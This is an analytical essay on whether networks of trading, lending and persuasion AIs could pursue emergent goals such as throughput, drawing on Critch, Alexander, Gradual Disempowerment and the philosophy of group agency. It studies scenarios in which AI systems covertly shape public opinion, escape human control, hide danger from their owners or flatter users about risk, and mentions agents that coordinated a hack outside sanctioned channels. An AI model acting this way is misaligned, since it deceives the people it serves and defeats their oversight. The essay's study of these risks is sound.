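# Emergent goals in networks of AI systems: could financial and persuasion AIs jointly pursue an objective nobody set?

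## What it would mean for a network of AIs to have a goal nobody gave it

In a group of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, an emergent goal is an objective that predicts what the group does as a whole although no single member has it. The idea comes from the study of insect colonies, markets and other systems in which many parts produce an orderly result without a leader. It matters for AI safety because, if a group can pursue something that none of its members pursues, an inspector could approve every member and still miss what the group is doing. Companies give narrow jobs, such as trading shares or placing advertisements, to separate AI systems, and those systems increasingly act on one another's results. Yet *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) warned that developers build and test AI systems in isolation.

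### A network of financial and persuasive AIs

A finance-persuasion network is a set of AIs in which some allocate money, others shape opinion, and each kind's work affects the other's results. How it works is easiest to see with a single company, such as a maker of patio heaters.

The company has had a good spring. A trading AI, which its owner judges by investment returns, buys the company's shares. A lending AI, which a bank judges by interest earned minus loans lost, offers it cheaper credit. A pricing AI in the company's web shop finds that a slightly lower price raises profit because many more people buy. The company spends some of this money on advertising, where an AI scored on clicks and purchases identifies the households most likely to want a heater. The heater makers' trade association uses a content AI to write posts about a proposed limit on outdoor heating, and scores the posts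 by how favourably readers respond. If the posts work and the city drops the limit, sales rise again, and the trading and lending AIs, which follow earnings, send the company still more money.

If the same thing happens across thousands of companies, money goes to whatever earns more of it. Companies use that money to reach more people, which raises demand and makes policy less strict. An observer who saw only the totals might say that the network as a whole is pursuing turnover, even though nobody wrote that goal into any of the systems.

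Some of the links already exist. Customers of the broker Robinhood will soon be able to let an AI agent trade by itself from a separate account, though by default the customer still approves each order, according to PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (2026). PYMNTS's *The Housing Market Hands More Decisions to AI* (2026) describes AI agents that help mortgage lenders shorten applications and handle routine servicing. But professional traders told St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, that the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships would keep them in work for a while. Reach can be bought through advertising, and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, took $63.06 billion in advertising revenue in the third quarter of 2026, 26% more than a year earlier, while the average price of an ad rose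 14% (EconoTimes, *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth as Free Cash Flow Swings to a Deficit*, 2026).

It is uncertain whether reach raises total demand. Advertising can sell one company's heaters, but the buyers may come from a rival. In *Advertising and Aggregate Consumption*, Molinari and Turino built a model of the US economy with a setting that ranges from advertisements only moving customers between firms, and so cancelling out, to every campaign adding to total demand. Fitted to US data from 1976 to 2006, the model implied that advertising raises consumption by 6.79% in the long run. In *The Relationship between Advertising and Consumption*, Wang and Gambaro (2019) studied nine years of industry data from five European Union countries and found that consumption helped to predict later advertising, but advertising did not help to predict later consumption. Both findings can be true, since nine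 years may be too short to show a slow effect. Still, the 6.79% estimate depends on the model's assumption that advertising leaves households dissatisfied with what they already have. The link from favourable opinion to softer policy is, at this stage, only an assumption of the example.

### Throughput, and what it is not

A more precise term than "turnover" is economic throughput, the rate at which money, goods, materials and energy pass through an economy, as distinct from the welfare the economy produces. The distinction goes back to the economist Kenneth Boulding. *Economics of the Coming Spaceship Earth* (Boulding, 1966) argued that an economy that treats the earth as limitless, which Boulding called a "cowboy economy", can plausibly measure its success by how much it extracts, makes, consumes and throws away. On an earth with finite reserves and finite room for waste, throughput is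 something "to be minimized rather than maximized", and the measure of success is the condition of the total stock, including human bodies and minds.

Gross output, value added and profit are more familiar than throughput and easy to confuse with it. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis illustrates them with a kayak maker (the figures here are invented). In a year the firm sells kayaks for $1,000,000 and uses up $600,000 worth of fibreglass, rubber, aluminium and energy. Its gross output, roughly its sales, is $1,000,000, and its value added is $400,000. Out of that it pays wages and taxes, and the remainder, perhaps $50,000, is profit. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the sum of value added over all industries. According to the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2014), GDP counts each activity once, while gross output counts some activities several times, because the fibreglass appears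 in its supplier's sales and again in the price of the kayak.

Boulding rightly considered the gross national product, a close relative of GDP, "a rough measure" of throughput. If two trading AIs repeatedly sell the same bond back and forth, a lot of money changes hands but the economy produces almost nothing. If every heater maker cuts prices to sell more, throughput rises but profits may fall. Materials and energy don't necessarily follow money either, so a network that doubles the speed of payments may not change how much steel is consumed. Anyone who claims that a network maximises throughput therefore has to say which flow they mean.

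More economic activity doesn't necessarily mean greater welfare. Boulding asked whether the good thing is eating or being well fed, and leaned towards being well fed, in which case the less food it takes the better. He wouldn't rule out, though, that activity itself might have some virtue. Molinari and Turino's more recent model also separates activity from welfare. In it, advertising raises GDP by 6.43% and hours worked by 11%, but households end up worse off because the extra consumption doesn't make up for the extra work. If a network of AIs did push an economy in this direction, the usual statistics would show an improvement.

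### Agents, objectives and emergence

An agent here is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of something, with some independence. Hammond and colleagues reserve the word for the more autonomous and goal-directed systems, and acknowledge that the line between these and ordinary software is unclear. An agent's objective is what its choices tend to bring about, and optimisation is the search for choices that bring about more of it. Many AI systems acquire their objectives through reward, a number that a training program assigns to the system's behaviour. Training then adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. A system rewarded for purchases will usually pursue them, but its objective may not match the reward exactly, so the reward rule is good evidence of the objective, not proof.

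When several agents optimise at once, each one's best choice depends on what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no agent can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose two heater makers each earn $10 million if neither advertises. If only one advertises, it earns $12 million and the other earns $5 million. If both advertise, each earns $7 million. Advertising pays better whatever the rival does, so both firms advertise and neither can gain by stopping alone, though each earns $3 million less than if neither advertised. Both firms are pursuing profit, but their joint profit is at its lowest and their advertising budgets are at their highest, so an outside observer might suppose that something was maximising those budgets.

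An arrangement like this can regularly produce a result that no participant aimed at, which is a form of emergence. Hammond and colleagues define emergent behaviour as behaviour that a system of interacting parts shows but none of the parts shows alone, and they distinguish it from mere accumulation. For example, if a thousand AIs each buy one share, the total of a thousand purchases is accumulation rather than emergence.

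Hammond and colleagues' standard example is the termite mound. A single termite may be incapable of building a mound, but the colony builds one quite proficiently. They use this example to illustrate emergent capabilities and, separately, emergent goals. It might be unreasonable, they write, to model one termite as having the goal of building a mound, but ascribing that goal to the colony could be highly predictive of what it does. They ascribe goals only where doing so helps to predict behaviour, an approach they take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and they leave aside whether the colony has anything like a mind. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) have since formalised this approach mathematically in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*.

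Their AI example is a hypothetical group of moderation bots on a large social network. Each bot is instructed only to increase user engagement or to filter out content that users dislike, yet together the bots "could subtly but systematically manipulate" users' political outlook. Suppose outrage holds attention and happens to favour one party. Opinion would then drift systematically towards that party for as long as the bots ran, but the drift would be a side effect rather than a goal, like the warming of a desk by a laptop. To justify the word "manipulate", which implies a goal, one would want to know what happens when something pushes opinion back the other way.

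Emergent agency is the only risk in Hammond and colleagues' survey without a case study. They could point to simple robots, modelled on termites, that build structures without central coordination, but they knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents, such as those that run on large language models. In February 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, the publisher's summary of the survey, acknowledged that most of the multi-agent dynamics it described had not yet emerged. Since then, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) has examined a group of OpenAI agents that coordinated a hack over a message board nobody had sanctioned, and *The Hermon Moment* (2026) argues that the board became an emergent entity, "less than corporate agency and more than statistical aggregation". The 2025 admission is therefore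 out of date about groups of agents, though it is harder to say whether it is also out of date about goals.

### Three readings of the same behaviour

If throughput in the finance-persuasion network has risen steadily since the AIs were introduced, at least three explanations are consistent with that rise.

On one account, the network has a collective goal, meaning an objective that predicts what the group does, including how it responds to interference, whether or not any member holds it. If throughput is that goal, and a government cap on advertising spending reduces it, throughput should recover even while the cap is in force. Lending AIs might ease credit, pricing AIs might cut prices, and content AIs might turn to unpaid endorsements, until throughput was back near its old path. Each AI would have its own reason for its part in the recovery, as each termite in a colony presumably does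 for its work, but throughput would still be the network's goal.

On another account, the rise in throughput is a regular by-product that the system does nothing to restore when something disturbs it. Under the cap, throughput falls and stays down, and the AIs keep earning what they can from the smaller economy. If advertising came back after the government lifted the cap, that would be weak evidence for either account, because each firm had a reason to advertise all along.

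The remaining explanation is more mundane: every owner may have told their AI to increase sales, in which case we would expect the total to grow. The group may then behave exactly as if it had a collective goal, but the goal is not emergent, since the individual AIs were already given it. Whether they have the same goal depends on what that means. Hammond and colleagues distinguish agents with identical preferences over outcomes from agents whose objectives are only symmetric, like two competitors who both want a prize that only one can win. A hundred AIs told to "increase my owner's sales" are symmetric. Each would take sales from the others, and none has the goal of raising the total. To share a goal in the strict sense, each AI would have to prefer a higher total even when its own owner lost by it. That is rare among people, but Hammond and colleagues observe that developers can easily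 give many AIs exactly the same goal.

These accounts call for different evidence. Evidence of shared goals would most obviously come from the members' instructions and reward rules, and from trials in which one member runs alone. Telling a goal from a by-product requires interfering with the system and seeing whether it compensates. The best interference is a change under which rival objectives predict different behaviour. For example, if a change in fees made slower trading more profitable and the network slowed down, its behaviour would fit the objective of profit rather than throughput.

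Scenarios cannot supply this kind of evidence. The AI researcher Andrew Critch has written stories about automated economies that drift towards ever more production. Such stories are useful because they lay out a mechanism step by step, which lets a reader see which step is weak, but they don't show how often the mechanism occurs. Mathematics can establish that agents of a certain type, under certain rules, must push some common quantity upwards. Researchers would still need to find out whether real markets follow those rules.

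Experiments provide the most direct evidence for the choice, since an experimenter can remove a member or block a channel and run the system again. In one trial from *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (2026), 25 language-model agents each controlled a small patch of a shared digital canvas, saw the entire canvas, and had instructions to do something together. People who play the same game tend to arrive at common shapes that nobody planned. The agents, with no further constraint on what they drew, produced elaborate separate pictures and no collective form. So putting AIs in contact, even with an explicit request to join in, does not guarantee that anything emerges.

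Systems in actual use are the hardest to interpret. Trading, lending and advertising AIs may all speed up in the same month because a central bank has cut interest rates, so their activity would correlate even if none of them had responded to another. Outsiders seldom see the reward rules, and Hammond and colleagues note that methods for measuring emergence may need information about deployed agents that even other AI developers lack. Researchers cannot rerun a national economy without its advertising AIs, but they can sometimes use a policy difference or a technical failure, such as an advertising cap that applies in one country but not its neighbour, or an outage that takes one firm's system offline for a day while the others keep running.

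## Scenarios in which automated firms drift towards maximum production

Writers who worry about automated economies have mostly made their case through stories, which can show that a path is coherent but not that it is likely. Each added step makes a story less likely, so one with six steps, each with an 80% chance of following from the last, has about a 26% chance of happening. This matters less if many routes lead to the same outcome, because some details can then be wrong without changing the result. Much of the disagreement between these writers and their critics is about whether automated economies have such an outcome.

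### The battery company

Scott Alexander's blog post *Ascended Economy?* (Slate Star Codex, 2016) describes an imagined economy that no longer serves anyone. It begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor believes in technology, the workers have families to support, the chief executive wants a yacht, the shareholders are saving for retirement, and a parent uses one of the cars to drive a child to football practice. The company exists to make a profit, but it depends on people pursuing these other purposes. Then it replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with a program that runs the business, and each replacement raises profit. An automated investment fund buys the shares. The batteries now go into lorries that carry raw materials to other automated companies. Once this has happened everywhere, automated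 banks lend to automated companies, and the economy grows without any human consumers.

Alexander also described a much smaller loop, in which one company turns steel into mining robots and another uses mining robots to produce steel. Each accepts either money or the other's product as payment. The two could keep trading until they had filled the universe with steel and robots that nobody else wanted. The pair comes close to having a collective goal, although neither company aims at their total output. If a flood destroyed half the robots, the steel company would presumably offer more steel for new ones, and output would recover.

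Alexander doubted that companies would form loops that serve no human, except by accident. The first companies have to sell to people, later ones can sell to those companies, and nobody has a reason to finance a company that serves no one. People should also remain the ultimate shareholders because they put up the first money, though he was unsure of this step. Small errors could add up to an accidental loop. Suppose a hundred layers of companies stand between a consumer and a mine, and each passes on 99% of the wishes it receives. Only about 37% of the consumer's wishes would reach the mine. Alexander mentions one real loop between programs, in which two pricing algorithms raised the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million. But he didn't expect the future to look like his story, because he thought a superintelligent AI would probably arrive before anyone could build an economy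 around lesser ones.

### The Production Web

Alexander's companies don't have to persuade anyone to grow. Persuasion plays a large part in one of the four versions of the Production Web, a story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) by Critch, a former algorithmic stock trader.

In the basic version, technology companies sell software that reads a firm's cash flows and internal messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can also direct their staff. Firms that are slower to automate fall behind. The most automated firms make deals with one another faster than people can, and a group of them in materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing becomes able to operate without outside suppliers. They sell to people very cheaply, so regulators who judge harm by its effect on consumers have no case against them. Board members can no longer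 tell whether the companies are serving people or only keeping them quiet. In the end the companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which their machines don't need.

Critch then changed the details, but both variants end the same way as the original. In one, the software automates engineers before managers. In the other, banks keep up by automating themselves, and governments demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and why. Some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries either follow or lose importance.

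In the variant closest to the finance-persuasion network, a fictional company called CoinMart launches a digital currency, GasCoin. More transactions will raise GasCoin's value, so CoinMart encourages them by giving away software that can bargain in ordinary language. Developers use the software to build decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which run on code and need no managers. The DAOs search the web for businesses that could profit from dealing with each other, arrange the deals by email and take a cut in GasCoin. There are five DAOs after a month and dozens after two.

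By day 90, many DAOs can predict how companies and the stock market will behave. One of them sets up anonymous news sites that publish true information about particular companies, chosen to make those companies more willing to deal with DAOs. The method works and other DAOs copy it. By day 150, almost every major company has an arrangement with a DAO. A DAO that has done well on the stock market buys property companies and builds free solar-powered homes, at first 10,000 a day and eventually 100,000. It gives many existing homeowners cars and yachts so that they won't press for regulation, while other DAOs subsidise the homes because they improve the public's view of DAOs. Almost everyone now reads news that DAOs have selected to make the new economy look good. Governments are slow to oppose something so generous. In the second year, three DAOs begin to cover the earth with factories that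 build more factories, and people discover too late that they can't stop them.

Money and public opinion reinforce each other here, much as in the patio-heater example. News makes deals easier, deals pay for more news, and public goodwill holds off rules that might slow either. Fact-checking would do little against the leaks, because they are true.

The story is an imperfect match for the finance-persuasion network, though. CoinMart wanted a high volume of transactions from the start, and Critch loosely describes each DAO's objective as "maximizing production and exchange" within its own industry. So somebody did set a goal close to throughput, and the story is partly about individual goals that the DAOs have in common. A single DAO may also both trade and publish, and so can time one to suit the other, whereas the network's separate AIs have no obvious way to do this. The housing subsidies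 are another weak point, because each DAO benefits from public goodwill whether or not it pays, and so has a reason to let the others pay. The final stage is also extremely fast. If each factory builds five more every day and none runs out of materials, one factory becomes about 60 million in ten days.

### Robust agent-agnostic processes

Critch told the story in several ways to draw attention to the pattern they share, which he calls a robust agent-agnostic process. It is robust because it continues when something disturbs one of the participants, and agent-agnostic because it doesn't much matter who carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person gets distracted, the others keep walking and the straggler catches up. Whoever is in front tends to choose the route, and different people may be in front at different times. If you wanted to keep one person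 away from the restaurant, it might be easier to talk the whole group out of going.

Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the concept, said it applies where roles such as producer and consumer explain events better than the particular agents who fill them. Knowing whether a market has monopolies, unions or captured regulators would then help more in predicting its behavior than knowing what any one company may decide.

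Critch thinks the process is probably made robust by a control loop, a mechanism that detects and corrects departures from some course, as a thermostat does with temperature. In the Production Web, the loop is competitive pressure, which, unlike a thermostat, has no set level at which it stops. A company that keeps its human managers loses business and then either automates or closes, and production gets faster in both cases.

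This is close to the idea of a collective goal, which also depends on how a group responds to interference. But the walkers don't have an emergent goal, since each of them wants to eat at the restaurant. The Production Web is a better candidate, because a company trying to survive needn't aim for high total production. Still, it isn't clear that competition restores total production when something reduces it. A company can also beat its rivals by buying them and closing their factories, which lowers output. Competition most directly corrects a lack of profit, and it would take a further argument to show that it also corrects a lack of production.

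Critch declines to call these processes agents because he thinks the term would cause too much confusion to be worth using. For readers who want to use it anyway, he informally defines an agent as a process that runs on other agents, has a boundary that cuts across theirs, and tends to keep working when someone interferes with one of them. A traffic jam might meet this definition, since it can persist while every car in it changes, so the definition needs something more, such as evidence of what the process is steering towards. In practice, Critch advises looking for control loops that don't belong to any of the usual actors, such as companies and governments, without treating the loops as people.

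The loop may also be weaker than the stories require. A later reviewer of the post objected that Critch assumes a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change. Big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against a company that automates too much. Competition would still push in the same direction, but changes that take the DAOs months might take decades.

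### Where the owners lose

Commenters on Critch's post, including the alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Paul Christiano, objected that his story seems to need AIs that fail their own companies' owners. A company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders would also automate, join the same network of trades, and produce just as efficiently. Even if strong competition forced it to reinvest most of its earnings, the wealth would still belong to the shareholders, who could spend some of it on food and clean water. If the AI refused to let them, or hid the danger from them, it would be misaligned in the ordinary sense, and the remedy would be to build better AIs.

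Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree and that competition reduces it. In his account, an automated chief executive first checks its plans with the board. The checks are slow, so the board tells it to go ahead without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will then suit the board less, and the board accepts this. Every board wishes the others would stop skipping the checks, but they fail to reach an agreement. Since the AI has followed its instructions throughout, Critch sees this mainly as a failure of bargaining between companies.

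This didn't satisfy the commenters. They answered that an AI that keeps its board content from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants is a central example of what alignment researchers are trying to prevent. They also thought that looking after people would weaken a company's competitive position very little. A simple calculation supports this second point, and suggests that competition of this sort would take a very long time to eliminate anyone. Suppose that wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income its owner reinvests. One owner reinvests 95% and spends the rest on human needs, while everyone else reinvests 99%. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, that owner's share of it has fallen by about 31%, but the owner is nearly 7,000 times richer.

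Critch expected the gap to open faster than that, because groups with one simple aim, such as gaining power, may cooperate better than groups with many aims. For instance, two automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less. But companies that serve human owners could make the same agreement if it benefited both, so the example doesn't show why the less human companies would outcompete the others.

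But owners can lose even when every AI does exactly what its owner wants. Suppose a thousand people each own one company, and each company can run a sales drive that earns its owner $100,000 but causes $300,000 of damage, such as air pollution, spread equally across all thousand owners. An owner who approves the drive gains $100,000 and suffers only $300 of the damage it causes. So all of them approve, and each ends up with $100,000 more in earnings and $300,000 of damage. One commenter on the post made the related point that a company can increase the value of its shares by poisoning its shareholders.

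No AI in this example is misaligned, yet throughput has risen past the point where it benefits anyone. This harm is much milder than extinction. Another commenter argued that if AIs honestly warned owners and governments of impending extinction, a few powerful governments would have the motive and the means to step in. Critch's extinction ending therefore seems to require either badly misaligned AIs or governments that fail to act on clear warnings. The milder harm requires neither, and the usual remedy for it is a law that binds every company. In the finance-persuasion network, however, the companies also pay for AIs that shape opinion about the law.

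### When economy, culture and state reinforce each other

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that such remedies could weaken everywhere at once, even without a sudden leap in AI or any plot among AIs. It holds that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to function, which may matter more. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product, and pay for labour about 60%. States need taxpayers and soldiers. Even a harmful ideology needs living believers, which limits the harm it can do. If AIs can do the work, generate the tax revenue, staff the security forces and spread the ideas, these systems need people less.

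Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state can influence one another in ways that help or harm people, so they won't necessarily keep one another in check. The tobacco industry, for example, spent money for decades to sway policy and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing people with AI likewise have a reason to spend some of the profit on winning over governments and the public, which lets them earn still more.

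Fixing one problem can also create another. If AI takes most jobs, a state could tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would then have money to live on, but they would depend on a state that no longer needed their taxes. This situation has been compared to that of countries that live off oil. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue that governments should tax AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. It overstates the case by claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both are high-income countries, and oil money can make a state less answerable to its citizens without making them poor.

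In Kulveit and colleagues' account, people and institutions follow local incentives, and human influence shrinks as a by-product. They don't claim that this process maximises a single quantity. But they expect those who resist automation to lose out to those who don't, and this selection could restore the trend after an interruption. They also expect the loss of influence to be effectively irreversible, which is a strong claim because people often delegate decisions and keep the power to take them back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and will never again have a realistic way to restore it.

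### Replies to *Gradual Disempowerment*

The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), called the argument one of the smarter ones but was "very far from convinced", and asked when humans had ever been in control. His question is a fair challenge to the view that people steer the economy now. It is a weaker objection to the claim that institutions treat people tolerably well because they need people, which could be true even if nobody has ever been in control.

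Tom Davidson made a more damaging reply in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He argued that humanity wouldn't necessarily lose its money if people stopped earning wages. If AIs earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs do earn wages, competition from cheap copies may push those wages down to the cost of running an AI, and governments could tax anything above that. Most people might still lose badly, since few own much capital. But a small group of people would then hold power, and it is hard to see how they would lose it too. They could ask truthful AIs whether they were about to lose control, and they would be few enough to make a deal. Davidson guessed that a world in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI was about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

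Davidson then tried to build the best case for the other side, and found it more convincing than he had expected. Much of it depends on persuasion. About 20 leading AI companies compete, along with hundreds of smaller firms that adapt their models. Many customers don't want to hear that humanity is squandering its future, so they choose AIs that flatter them and play down the risk, and companies supply them. Some people still buy truthful AIs, but they tend to use AI less and start fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. As sellers compete for customers, the customers gradually persuade themselves to give up control, even though no one is trying to seize power. This scenario is closer to the finance-persuasion network than the DAO scenario is, because nobody starts out wanting more transactions. But it assumes that the AIs are somewhat misaligned, and Davidson doubts that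 this would last if millions of capable AIs were working to fix it.

Most of these accounts leave out resistance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the feedback in *Gradual Disempowerment* always makes matters worse, as though society would put up no serious opposition. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood's writers went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, since the European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States does and China's Communist Party controls it tightly. These differences would hinder a uniform worldwide drift.

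Some of these examples are consistent with a robust process. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and Critch had in mind a process that recovers from attacks. Jedlička also describes a bloc of people whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry and who would defend it against its opponents, which could help the process recover. Lasting rules, like those the writers demanded, would be better evidence that people can change the course of automation.

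Nobody in this debate has derived a probability from data. In the comments on his 2021 post, Critch gave at least a 10% chance that competition between two or more cultures would lead them to give up control of their technology until humanity died out. By 2024, in a passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, he saw a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to advanced AI and die out as a result, in addition to the risk from other dangers. The two estimates describe slightly different events, but they show how much such judgements can change.

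### Changing the AIs or changing the competition

Critch distinguishes two ways to intervene. One is to change the agents by making sure every AI has a strong preference against pushing people aside. The other is to change the structure by reducing competitive pressure and giving companies better ways to cooperate. He thinks both are valuable and probably necessary, though he admits it isn't yet clear how much competitive pressure is tolerable.

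In the patio-heater example, changing an agent might mean replacing the trade association's content AI with one that won't mislead readers. If the new posts are less effective, the heater makers may move their money to a less scrupulous association. A structural change would be a city rule requiring every industry post to name its sponsor. Obeying it would not put any association at a disadvantage to its rivals. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more value a restriction sacrifices, the more reason people have to get around it, and that countries that restrict AI may fall behind those that don't.

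The choice is less clear when every association rents its content AI from the same developer, because a change to that one model changes all of them at once, and no association gains an advantage from being less honest. An observer can also learn what causes the misleading posts by seeing what happens after a single AI is replaced. If the association switches to an honest AI and the heater makers hire someone else to mislead the city, the cause is the competition between them, whereas if the misleading posts stop for good, the cause was probably the old AI.

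## When it is right to say that a group has a goal

If competition keeps the misleading posts coming whichever AI writes them, one might say that the heater makers, as a group, aim to mislead the city. Philosophers disagree about when such a statement is literally true. Some ask only whether the statement helps predict what the group does. Others also ask what goes on inside the group, or how its behaviour came about. The finance-persuasion network meets some of these standards much better than others.

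### Goals as patterns

The intentional stance sets the easiest standard to meet. Taking this stance towards something means assuming that it has certain beliefs and goals, and predicting that it will do whatever would serve those goals if its beliefs were true. Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) gives the example of a person who sees a brick flying towards them. Anyone can predict that the person will duck, even though working this out by following every nerve signal would be impossible. Dennett holds that a system really does have the goals if such predictions succeed often and in many situations.

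He explained what "really" means here with a picture of 900 dots, whose rows run ten black, ten white, ten black and so on. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, but a picture with no errors can be sent as a short rule. If a random 1% of the dots have the wrong colour, an efficient list of the exceptions adds about 73 bits. With a quarter wrong, the list takes about 730 bits, so the rule and list together are still a little shorter than the dot-by-dot version. With half wrong, they are no shorter. On this view, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than listing the data in full, even if nobody has found that description yet.

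Describing a system by its goals can take far fewer words than describing its parts. In the Game of Life, each cell in a grid switches on or off according to one fixed rule about its neighbours. In principle, about ten trillion cells could be arranged into a computer that plays chess, although no single cell plays chess. Working out the computer's next move from the rule alone would mean calculating trillions of cells over many thousands of steps, but someone who recognised that it was playing chess could predict the move by looking for a good one.

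In the finance-persuasion network, predicting what each AI will do from its own score is the equivalent of the dot-by-dot list. Suppose a regulator stops banks from lending to heater makers. The throughput hypothesis predicts that money will reach them by another route and that activity will recover, without specifying which AI will find the route. If this short hypothesis also correctly predicts the responses to an advertising cap and a tax on share trading, it has replaced a great deal of calculation. But if an analyst keeps adding exceptions, such as "unless slower trading pays better", the hypothesis soon stops saving any calculation.

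The group could have the goal of raising throughput even if no AI contains an instruction to do so. Dennett argued that many small causes can together produce an orderly pattern "as if by a hidden hand", and that selection can preserve it. A bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics, though the bird contains no statement of them. His standard still excludes some patterns that people believe they see. He remarked that astrologers see patterns too, but nobody has got rich by betting on them. To meet this standard, someone who believes the group has the throughput goal should be able to win bets against a rival who knows only the AIs' individual scores.

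### Groups that form their own judgements

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List (2021) says that an agent must have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. Predictability is good evidence of these states but not the same thing as having them. List thinks that companies, courts and governments can qualify as agents, because social scientists cannot explain what they do without treating them as agents. This gives a provisional reason to think that their agency is real, much as the usefulness of gravity in physics is a reason to believe in gravity. Pedestrians who happen to be on the same street don't qualify, and neither do workers on strike, even though the workers act together and may share an intention.

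It isn't obvious how a group could have a view beyond those of its members. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, illustrate the difficulty with a court of three judges. The law makes a defendant liable for breach of contract only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
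| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, but different majorities hold that there was a contract, that the defendant broke it, and that the defendant isn't liable. The defendant wins if the court votes directly on liability, but loses if the court votes on the two premises and infers liability from the results.

In another of their examples, three workers who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety guard. They agree to do it only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different one of these points, so all three oppose the purchase, but each point has a two-to-one majority. If the company follows the majority view on each point, it will buy a guard that every member opposes.

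List and Pettit proved that this problem is general. When a group has to judge at least two separate propositions and their combination, no procedure can accept every possible set of consistent individual judgements, count all members equally, handle every proposition by the same rule, and always give the group a complete and consistent view. The result is related to Kenneth Arrow's theorem about rankings, which generalises the problem of voting cycles. To be consistent, a group must therefore sometimes overrule its majority, and it needs a way of deciding when.

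The finance-persuasion network has no such procedure. Its trading AI may buy heater shares because it expects the city to drop the limit on outdoor heating, while its lending AI charges more because it expects the limit to stay. If one bank owned both programs, its risk committee could notice the conflict and settle on one forecast. In the network, nothing reconciles the two forecasts until one of the AIs eventually loses money. A share price could perhaps serve as a collective belief about a company's prospects, since many AIs contribute to it and act on it, but a representation of a desired level of throughput is harder to find. The network as described is therefore probably not an agent by List's standard, although each company in it may be one.

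Flanagan (2017) disputes that a group agent has to be rational. It argues that a group's intention must follow from its members' attitudes by some rule, such as a majority vote, and that the voting results then show group agency to be non-rational. On this view, the network could have a goal despite its inconsistency, but only if some rule turned the AIs' separate aims into a common intention.

Townsend's *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency* raises a puzzle about how group agents begin. In Pettit's theory, people become a group agent by undertaking to reason as a group, but it seems that only an agent could do that. AIs could avoid the puzzle if a company connected them and gave them a procedure for settling conflicts. The group would then have an organiser, who would probably also have given it a purpose. The group could still surprise its organiser, as the workers' company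 might surprise the workers.

Whether a group is an agent can affect who is held responsible for the harm it causes. In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sank in the English Channel and almost 200 people died. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, yet no individual bore legal responsibility in proportion to the disaster. List uses the case to argue that such companies should themselves be held responsible, for example through their assets or their permission to operate. A loose network of AIs has neither, so a court would gain little by calling it an agent and would still have to pursue the companies that run its members.

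### Effects that explain their causes

Favourable posts about heaters could raise throughput without that being the reason they appear. Saying that they appear because they raise throughput would be a functional explanation, one that explains something by its effects. The philosopher G. A. Cohen and the social theorist Jon Elster long disagreed about when social scientists may use such explanations.

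Cohen's *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978) defended Marx's view that societies have the property rules they have because those rules help production develop. Cohen thought evidence could support such an explanation before anyone knew the mechanism. If a practice regularly appears where it would have a certain effect, and not elsewhere, its tendency to have that effect may explain why it appears. Before Darwin, for example, people could have had good reason to believe that birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly.

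Elster replied, in *Marxism, Functionalism, and Game Theory* (1982) and other works, that such a regularity might arise because a third factor causes both the practice and the conditions in which it would be useful. He therefore wanted evidence of a feedback loop, in which the effect helps to keep the practice going even though the people involved neither intend the effect nor recognise the connection. In his view, social scientists often showed that an institution benefited somebody and then assumed the loop existed.

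Cohen's point is fair, since doctors can know that a drug works before they know how. But it depends on having many comparable cases. For the finance-persuasion network, a researcher would need to compare industries or countries where persuasion would raise throughput with others where it wouldn't. Without that comparison, Elster's demand is more useful, because the loop can be traced.

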